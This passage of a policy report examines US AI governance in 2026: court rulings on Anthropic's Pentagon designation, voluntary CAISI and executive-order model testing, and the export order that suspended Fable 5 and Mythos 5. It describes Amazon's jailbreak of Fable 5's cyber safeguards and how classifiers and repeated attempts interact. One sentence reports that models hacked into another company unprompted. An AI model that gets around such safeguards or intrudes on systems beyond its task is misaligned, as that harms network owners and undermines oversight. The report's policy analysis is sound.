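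The wording of the two laws may explain part of the disagreement between the courts. Section 3252 refers to an "adversary", while the 2018 Act refers to "any person", which makes it easier to apply to an American company with no hostile ties. The judges also differed on how much to defer to the Pentagon. Lin wanted a concrete reason to suspect sabotage. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Katsas and Rao suggested at the hearing that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier were enough.

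The majority had reason to be cautious, because judges are poorly placed to predict which suppliers will be reliable in wartime. But every frontier model is unpredictable, so under this reasoning a company's military business could depend on whether the Pentagon trusts it. Anthropic made a similar objection on 13 October, when it asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

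Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear Anthropic's case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction. Anthropic's case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

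### What the courts added

Anthropic could challenge the American order in public, whereas Chinese law gave Manus no right to appeal. Anthropic first saw the factual basis for its designation after it sued, when the government had to produce Michael's memo, and the company could then answer the memo's claims. In written filings, government lawyers dropped the claim about disabling Claude during an operation and conceded that Hegseth's ban on contractors had no basis in statute.

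The NDRC reversed the sale of Manus in one sentence without giving reasons, whereas Lin explained her ruling in 59 pages. The D.C. Circuit majority also had to explain why it sided with the Pentagon, so Henderson could dispute its reasoning in her dissent and Anthropic could challenge it in its petition.

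## Voluntary model testing by the US government

While the Pentagon and Anthropic were in a dispute over how the military could use a model it already had, other federal agencies wanted to test what new models could do before their release. These agencies need the developers' consent because no federal law requires a company to let the government test a model.

### From compulsory reports to voluntary tests

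President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, using the Defense Production Act to require developers to report on their largest models. A company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department how it protected the weights and what its own safety tests had found. The order did not entitle officials to the model itself, so they could not check the results by repeating the tests. Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

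Hands-on testing began separately, by agreement. Biden's Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The Trump administration kept the institute, renamed it CAISI and renegotiated its agreements. By May 2026 five developers had signed:

- Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*
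- Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in agreements announced on 5 May 2026

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI can test models before and after release under the agreements. Specialists from other agencies can take part, in classified facilities if necessary. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

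This is better access than the Chinese standard calls for, but each developer decides how much to give. NIST's description does not mention fine-tuning, internal activations, weights or company records. The agreements are meant to encourage "voluntary product improvements", so developers may ignore the testers' findings. Meta, which develops frontier models, was not among the five.

### Mythos Preview and the change of policy

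In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company supplied it only to selected organisations. Within weeks the administration was reconsidering safety measures it had once dismissed, as Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports. The White House Office of the National Cyber Director held one meeting with technology and security companies and another with trade groups. It also discussed having the Pentagon test any model that federal, state or local governments use.

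Hacking probably persuaded officials where more general warnings about AI had not, because it threatened the government's own computers. The same model could also help defend them. The order that Trump eventually signed addresses both concerns by directing agencies to strengthen their networks and, where appropriate, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain the most capable models for defence. The Congressional Research Service sees a wider shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security.

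The White House had a draft order ready in late May and had invited leading AI executives, but abruptly postponed the signing (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). Trump said he worried that the order would weaken American companies' lead over China (NHPR, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes its text as nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May.

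The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable changes between the draft and the final order. The final order allows the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in the draft; some in the industry had wanted 14. Trump also added the commerce secretary, whose department contains CAISI, to the officials whom agencies must consult when designing the tests and the voluntary framework.

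Taking part was voluntary in both versions, so the shorter period mainly limits how thorough a test can be. METR's eleven-week study at Anthropic would have fitted into 90 days but not into 30. But AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a full month would be generous by the usual standard. The month is also a maximum, so a developer could offer only three days and still be within the order's terms.

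### What section 3 of the order provides

The testing provisions are all in section 3. As printed in the Federal Register, they work as follows:

1. **Benchmark.** The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber defence agency CISA, with other officials, had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. **Threshold.** The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
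3. **Inquiry.** A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
4. **Access.** The developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use apply.
5. **Partners.** The developer and the government together select the partners who will get the model early.
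6. **No licence.** Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or approval for developing or releasing a model.

Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* points out that a developer whose model is good at hacking will probably have to ask officials whether the order covers it, because the benchmarking process is classified. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that an intelligence agency makes that decision instead of a civilian body such as NIST.

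A good reason to choose the NSA is that its staff know more than almost anyone about breaking into networks and defending them. But the agency also spies on foreign governments, so a model that can break into their computers is useful to it as well as dangerous. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling the national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. The order's fourth step requires rules on use, which would have to specify whether the NSA may use a model for its own operations while testing it.

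The order covers models still in development, which China's Interim Measures exempt. However, its 30-day access period is tied to a planned release, so the period has no starting point if a company keeps a powerful model for its own researchers. The order also does not provide for a model to fail testing. "Covered" means that a model is good at hacking, not that it is unsafe, and section 3 gives officials no power to delay or change a covered model.

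The ban on licensing limits only what officials can do under section 3, and the order preserves all the powers that agencies have under other laws. Later in June, the government used one of these powers, export control, to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer deciding whether to volunteer its next model has to consider such powers. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the suspension might affect companies' willingness to comply.

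Volunteering also carries risks for developers. Officials may ask probing questions about a model's design and training data, and the Congressional Research Service warns that details collected in federal systems could attract hackers. The order creates no rights that a company can enforce against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to sue under some other law or agreement.

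### When the 30 days begin

The executive order places the 30 days of government access before the developer's planned release of a model to "other trusted partners". Many accounts instead place the 30 days before the model's public release, including EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* and Forlini's (2026) *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

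Suppose a developer plans to release a model to banks and security firms on 1 September and to the public on 1 December. Under the order, the government could receive the model as early as 2 August, up to 30 days before the banks and security firms. Under the common account, the government would get access on 1 November, two months after them. The order's timing is better for security because officials can find a serious danger before the developer shares the model with other firms, and they have time to influence which firms receive it.

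The order's wording fits a staged release like that of Mythos Preview. It fits badly if a developer releases a model directly to the public, because there is no partner release to count back from. Officials could count back from the public launch instead, but a developer could answer that the order doesn't mention a public launch. The order also doesn't define "trusted partners".

### The unpublished framework

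A White House official told Axios that the framework through which companies take part was complete by its 1 August deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with a larger group, which according to Forlini included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* also lists Google among the companies taking part.

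The White House did not plan to publish it, three people familiar with the discussions said in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News (2026) reported on the delay. The order and the press accounts leave large gaps:

| Subject | Disclosed | Undisclosed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Risks tested | Advanced cyber abilities | Any others, such as help with biological weapons |
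| Access | Up to 30 days before release to partners | Whether testers get more than a version without safeguards |
| Trusted partners | The developer and the government select them together | Who they are, and whether foreign governments qualify |
| Open-weight models | Officials discussed them with companies | What the framework asks of their developers |
| A dangerous result | The order attaches no penalty | What officials would ask the developer to do |

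The most serious gap is the narrow range of risks tested. The order requires a benchmark only for hacking, and the AI Now Institute judges from leaks that the framework leaves out many of the main AI safety concerns. CAISI also assesses biological risks, so the government may learn about them through its separate agreements with developers. But five companies had signed those agreements by May, and outsiders cannot tell whether the agreements and the framework work together.

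Even for hacking, a test of ability doesn't measure how readily a model breaks into a network when nobody intends it to. Testers would need different experiments to find that out. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later disclosed three similar incidents.

The government had already started reviewing models before the framework was in place. It worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that officials had received its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. So at least the large developers with the most to lose from a dispute with Washington do take part. Still, the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to participate, the threshold covers too few models or the review is too short. Chinese developers have little reason to send their models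 to the NSA, and AISI found that the best open-weight models are only months behind the proprietary ones in hacking.

### Should the framework be secret?

Officials have only briefly defended their decision in public. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. When Axios raised this, a White House official replied that being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

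There are better arguments for secrecy. Developers who knew the benchmark's tasks could train their models on them. A published threshold would also reveal what level of hacking the NSA finds worrying. A report that a model can break into a certain kind of system would help attackers until someone fixed the flaw.

But these arguments apply to test questions and fresh results, not to the rules of the process. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how a developer submits a model, how long officials may keep it or who settles a disagreement. Twenty-eight organisations made a similar distinction in a letter to Trump on 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of the framework, but asked for its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The signatories ranged from the conservative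 Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Center for American Progress.

The letter also warned that sharing the framework with only the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. Few of them have a model that would meet a high threshold today, but at the pace AISI measured, some soon will. A company that was not at the August meeting cannot plan its release around rules it hasn't seen. Members of Congress are also drafting laws on frontier models without full access to the framework.

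Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to the combination of "secret, voluntary rules". If the rules were secret but compulsory, the public would at least know that every developer had to follow them. Customers and journalists could ask a company why it had not taken part in a voluntary scheme if the rules were public. China is secretive about results but publishes the list of risks and the pass marks that its chatbots have to meet.

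### Who controls CAISI?

CAISI used to publish some of its findings. In June 2026 the White House told it to stop issuing public reports on advanced models, citing national security, according to *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026). Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* attributes the instruction to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Testing continued, but the results now stay inside the government, though those from a joint test with AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3 did become public. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

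The centre has also lost two directors. The administration hired the first in April and fired that person within days. The second, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). NIST's head has filled in since then. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

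By October the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report keeps the older abbreviation, CAISI. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes a presidential order to replace the words "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch. The new name matches that order but does not by itself make the testers less independent.

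Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (12 October 2026) relayed The Information's report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI.

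Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others expect CAISI to gain prominence and perhaps money from being closer to the president. Both could happen. CAISI cannot compel a company to do anything, so its warning about a dangerous model is more useful if it quickly reaches someone who can act on it. But the people who receive the warning are also responsible for keeping American AI ahead of China's, which gives them a reason to play down bad news.

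The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October, has the same mixture of aims. Trump told it to coordinate federal policy to maintain the United States' lead and protect Americans' interests, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Its members also include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

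Another member of the government's AI task force is Emil Michael, Anthropic's main opponent in its dispute with the Pentagon. He negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and wrote the memo justifying the company's designation as a supply chain risk. Anthropic submits models to the government for testing, and there is no public evidence that his membership has affected a test.

The administration has meanwhile asked companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). By early November the administration had not explained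 how it would monitor compliance. CAISI would be an obvious choice for the technical part of that work, but its reports go only to the government, so the public would not learn what it found.

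## The US export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also controls what American companies may export. On 12 June 2026 it used that power to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and the department withdrew the order 18 days later. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in public use.

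### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same model underneath, with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defending computer networks. Fable 5 went to the general public with several layers of protection:

- Anthropic trained the model to refuse dangerous requests.
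- Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation, block requests and answers that look like help with a cyberattack.
- Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days, so that its staff can investigate jailbreaks and stop people who use them.

The classifiers block clear attacks, ambiguous requests, such as requests to find security flaws, and a wide band of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band a safety margin. If a jailbreak gets the model to answer a request inside the margin, the classifier has failed, but the attacker may have gained nothing useful.

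Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI and several private groups spent thousands of hours in total trying to break these safeguards before the launch, and that none found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. A person close to the company said the government had approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

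Two days after the launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was responding to an official request for feedback, a source told Cai and Haslett (2026) in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*. Amazon's researchers had found prompts that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

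Senior officials met on Friday morning, 12 June, and around noon asked to speak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He was on the phone within 75 minutes, according to a person close to the company. In three calls that afternoon, officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing the export controls. The company had 90 minutes to pull the model, a source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan.

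David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials had no choice because Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It complained that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. An afternoon of phone calls was very little time to settle a technical dispute, especially if Anthropic had no written evidence to examine.

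### Why the ban shut out Americans too

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before sending the models abroad or releasing them to a "foreign person" inside the United States, a category that excludes citizens and permanent residents. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not require a general shutdown. It threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience.

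Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, so the company might have blocked users in Toronto, but it could not have distinguished a Canadian working in Chicago from an American living there. Chamberlain Hrdlicka, a law firm, points out that Anthropic had not collected nationality data, in keeping with its emphasis on privacy. With a deadline that evening, the company could reliably comply only by switching the models off for everyone.

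Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, since a worldwide outage puts more pressure on officials than a partial one, but the missing nationality data is enough to explain the decision.

The shutdown also cut off any American criminal who, under the letter's terms, could have kept using Fable 5 with the same jailbreak. Export law restricts who receives a technology, so it is poorly suited to a product that is dangerous no matter who uses it.

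### The two provisions in Lutnick's letter

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell a particular company, usually in private, that it now needs a licence. These notices take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. BIS has often used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) observes that this type of notice was familiar but that applying one to every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

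Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, section 4817 of Title 50 of the US Code, is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and concerns emerging technologies essential to national security. Under the text published by FindLaw, officials from several departments must first identify such technologies through a process that includes public comment. The commerce secretary may then control an "identified" technology, including by informing a person that a licence is necessary. The law therefore allows a private letter, but only for technology identified through that process. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power.

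When deciding how strict a control should be, the secretary must also consider which countries already face restrictions and who is likely to use the technology. It is hard to see how these factors lead to the same licence requirement for a programmer in Canada and a military hacker in China.

The other provision, section 744.22 of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence service. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the risk had a factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But the rule applies only to certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while the letter applied everywhere. A ban limited to those countries would have been easier to defend, but it might have changed little because Anthropic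 already prohibits the use of its products from within China.

Anthropic could also have invoked an exception for published software. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this defence plausible, because the export regulations exempt software that has been widely disseminated. The government could answer that Anthropic never published the weights and that customers could only send requests to its servers. But if using Fable 5 counts as receiving it, Anthropic had arguably disseminated it to hundreds of millions of people. The exception would not have helped with Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

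### Is using a model an export?

The hardest legal question is what, if anything, Anthropic was exporting. When someone in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on Anthropic's computers and only the answer goes to France. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three possible targets for export control.

| Possible export | Who would need a licence to receive it | Main difficulty for the government |
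|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who can access them, or anyone abroad who gets a copy | Ordinary customers never receive them |
| Dangerous answers, such as attack code | Foreign users who ask for them | Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not single out any kind of answer |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated remote use of software as outside export control |

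The government's strongest argument was for restricting foreign employees' access to the model weights at Anthropic. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Rozenshtein warns that such a control might also lock out researchers the company needed to fix the jailbreak.

Individual answers could count as "technology" if they contained information needed to make or use something the regulations already control, such as certain hacking tools. But a ban on dangerous answers would not by itself justify a ban on help with a cover letter. The government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the two, which was the factual question in dispute.

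Lutnick's order makes sense only if all remote use is an export. But BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving people remote access to software is not an export if the underlying technology or source code isn't transferred. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Congress would have little reason to consider such a bill if BIS could already control remote use.

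The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Repeated use can thus transfer some of a model's ability even though the weights stay put, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the regulations do not treat sharing the runnable version as a deemed export. If that possibility does not make sharing ordinary software a controlled release, it is unclear why the possibility of distillation should make access to a chatbot one.

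Legal opinion was divided, though less evenly than it first appeared. Rozenshtein found the legal authority "plausible", but he published his article the day before Bloomberg printed the letter and had to guess which provisions it cited. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and are meant for technology with civilian and military uses, such as a frontier model. This argument supports controls on a model's weights better than controls on conversations with it. Phillips-Robins read the full letter and called it "legally deeply flawed" because there was no export to restrict (*Why Commerce's Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed*, 2026).

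BIS could have strengthened its claim by publishing a rule. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary entry on the list of controlled items, with technical criteria that every developer could check its models against. The Biden administration had made a rule for model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025 as a burden on innovation.

### Speech and due process

Anthropic or its customers could also have argued that the order violated the Constitution. Courts have sometimes protected computer code from export rules. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997), the Northern District of California struck down parts of the regulations in a case brought by a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code. He had written that code himself, but it is less clear who is speaking when a model answers a question, or whether restricting hacking help restricts speech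 at all. Blackman and Flores (2026) told the Supreme Court in August, in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, that appeals courts disagree about when the First Amendment covers code.

A narrower argument comes from the Berman Amendment, which stops the president from using economic sanctions to block "informational materials". According to Harvard Law Review, this limit applies to sanctions but not to export regulations. However, section 4817 bars the commerce secretary from using that section against technology described in the part of the US Code that contains the amendment. By relying on section 4817, Lutnick may have made his order subject to the amendment's limit. A court would still have had to decide whether an AI model or its answers are informational materials.

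Anthropic could have complained on due process grounds that officials acted before showing it the evidence. Judge Lin accepted a similar complaint in August about the company's designation as a supply chain risk. The government could point out that Amodei had three calls in which to respond. Courts have also been reluctant to interfere with export controls. In a case reproduced in Open Casebook's *Export Control*, an appeals court rejected a due process challenge from two people convicted of shipping restricted electronics to China. In Midpage's summary of *Defense Distributed v. United States*, a court declined to find that officials had exceeded their authority by treating files posted on the public internet as exports. Unlike those files, which anyone abroad could download, Fable 5 was not available to download.

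No court ruled on any of these arguments, so BIS can make the same claim again without a judgment against it. Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of suing. Its customer Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June after its Canadian developers lost access to the model they worked with, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion dropped the case in July, after Anthropic had restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

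### Was Fable 5 dangerous enough to stop?

Officials believed they had "proof". A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings. Sacks wrote that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. An unnamed official told Axios that the government was not targeting other models because none had become as capable as Mythos.

Anthropic answered that weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done. It gave the tasks in Amazon's report to models including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, and all three found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw.

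If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not deprive attackers of anything Amazon had found. But they don't prove that the jailbreak was harmless, because both weak and strong models can do easy tasks. The important question was whether the same technique would get Fable 5 to do things that only a Mythos-level model can do. Anthropic said it did not, and that the answers fell within the safety margin. An outsider would need Amazon's prompts, access to Fable 5 and much harder tasks to check this.

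The two sides were also applying different standards. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?*, contrasts controls based on incremental risk with controls based on capability. Anthropic's comparison is a strong defence if the test is incremental risk, which Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk. The capability standard justifies controls if a model with dangerous skills has unreliable safeguards. Hoefer sees a serious case for this stricter standard, because officials cannot withdraw a capability once it has spread. But if, as Anthropic suspects, no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, the standard could justify blocking almost any frontier model.

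Officials gave several reasons for the order, and each implied a different condition for lifting it. If the jailbreak was the problem, Anthropic could fix it. But an official told Axios the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which Anthropic could not do by changing Fable 5 (*Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). Semafor's sources said the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but they could not say what the suspicion was based on. Anthropic said officials had never raised Chinese access with it.

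Some observers suspected that the government issued the order to punish the company for its quarrel with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, while Sacks denied any connection to the quarrel. The government soon reversed the order, which suggests that punishment was not the main aim, but the quarrel could still have made officials quicker to act.

Very little of the evidence was public. Anthropic described Amazon's report and its own comparison in a blog post, but outsiders had neither the report nor a written finding from the NSA. AISI, one of the few foreign institutions able to check the claims, was evaluating the models when the order cut off its access. CAISI tested the safeguards, but its opinion is known publicly only through Anthropic, which said the centre found both the old and the new versions "extraordinarily strong". Outsiders could not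 compare this phrase with the full results because the White House had told CAISI that month to stop publishing reports on advanced models. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, Commerce's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that its secretary had judged inadequate.

The clearest independent support for Anthropic came from about 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, who wrote a letter asking officials to lift the order. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes their view that the models are good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". They also warned that the shutdown took a useful tool away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. Their expertise gives the letter weight, but they were judging AI hacking tools in general and did not have to reproduce Amazon's test before signing.

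### How Anthropic got the models back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the shutdown. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that he kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under export controls, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes sense if officials were more worried about unknown users than about the model's abilities.

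Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Attackers can still try repeatedly. If a filter stops exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and monitoring might catch someone who keeps trying. Anthropic also said the answers that still got through were not detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier blocked more harmless coding requests than the old one.

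Anthropic also made four commitments to the US government:

1. **Early access.** For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, officials can test both the model and its safeguards before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's engineers.
2. **Information sharing.** Anthropic will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and give them the new safeguards to test.
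3. **Joint research.** It will provide staff and a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing and research.
4. **Common standards.** It will work with officials and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Access to the safeguards is the most valuable addition, because it would let officials look for a bypass before the public can. But the promise does not specify how long officials will have or whether they may fine-tune the model. The promised access also might not have prevented the June dispute, since the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and Amazon still found something new.

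Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks, which is meant to make the next dispute easier to settle. The table shows the scale's four criteria and how Amazon's finding might score.

| Criterion | What would earn a high score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives even experts much more help than existing tools | Low, if weaker models can do the same |
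| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Low, by Anthropic's account |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works within a try or two and takes little skill to turn into an attack | Unclear without the prompts |
| Discoverability | The technique is already widely known | Unclear; Semafor's report of Chinese use would raise the score if true |

Such a scale would at least have shown Amodei and the officials where they disagreed. But its first criterion builds in the incremental standard that Anthropic favours, which a government that cares only about capability may not accept. The proposal also set no score at which officials should restrict a model, so Amodei and the officials could agree that a jailbreak was moderately severe and still disagree about whether to act.

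Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Lutnick's final letter let him reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, and that it set no criteria for doing so and no procedure for appeal. The law firm represented Legion, which had a grievance, but it quotes the letter directly. *License to model* (2026), from the law firm HSF Kramer, cites Anthropic's experience as evidence that negotiating can work better than suing. Anthropic did get its models back much faster than it got a ruling on the Pentagon's designation, but it gave up the chance to find out whether the order was legal.

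### Congress asks for the rules

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked who had evaluated the model, whether other models had the same abilities and what Anthropic must do to get the order lifted. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public process in section 4817, and if not, what allowed it to skip those steps.

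Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered part of this at a House hearing in July. He testified that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences but don't have to approve an "is informed" letter. This explanation may describe BIS procedure correctly, but it does not address whether several departments had first identified frontier models as an emerging technology, as section 4817 requires.

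Kessler also denied that the order was "based on a phone call" and said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But Jassy raised the alarm on Thursday, and Lutnick's letter arrived on Friday afternoon. Either CAISI assessed the jailbreak in about a day, or the evaluation consisted largely of tests from before the release, when, according to a source, the government approved Fable 5.

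Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer come forward if testing was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in Trump's June order. After this answer, declining to volunteer would be a considerable risk for a developer. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to every company.

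The threat of an export order works best against companies that don't release their model weights. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls need a physical chokepoint, which software lacks. But Fable 5 had one, because every request went through computers that Anthropic controlled, and the company shut off access on the evening of the order.

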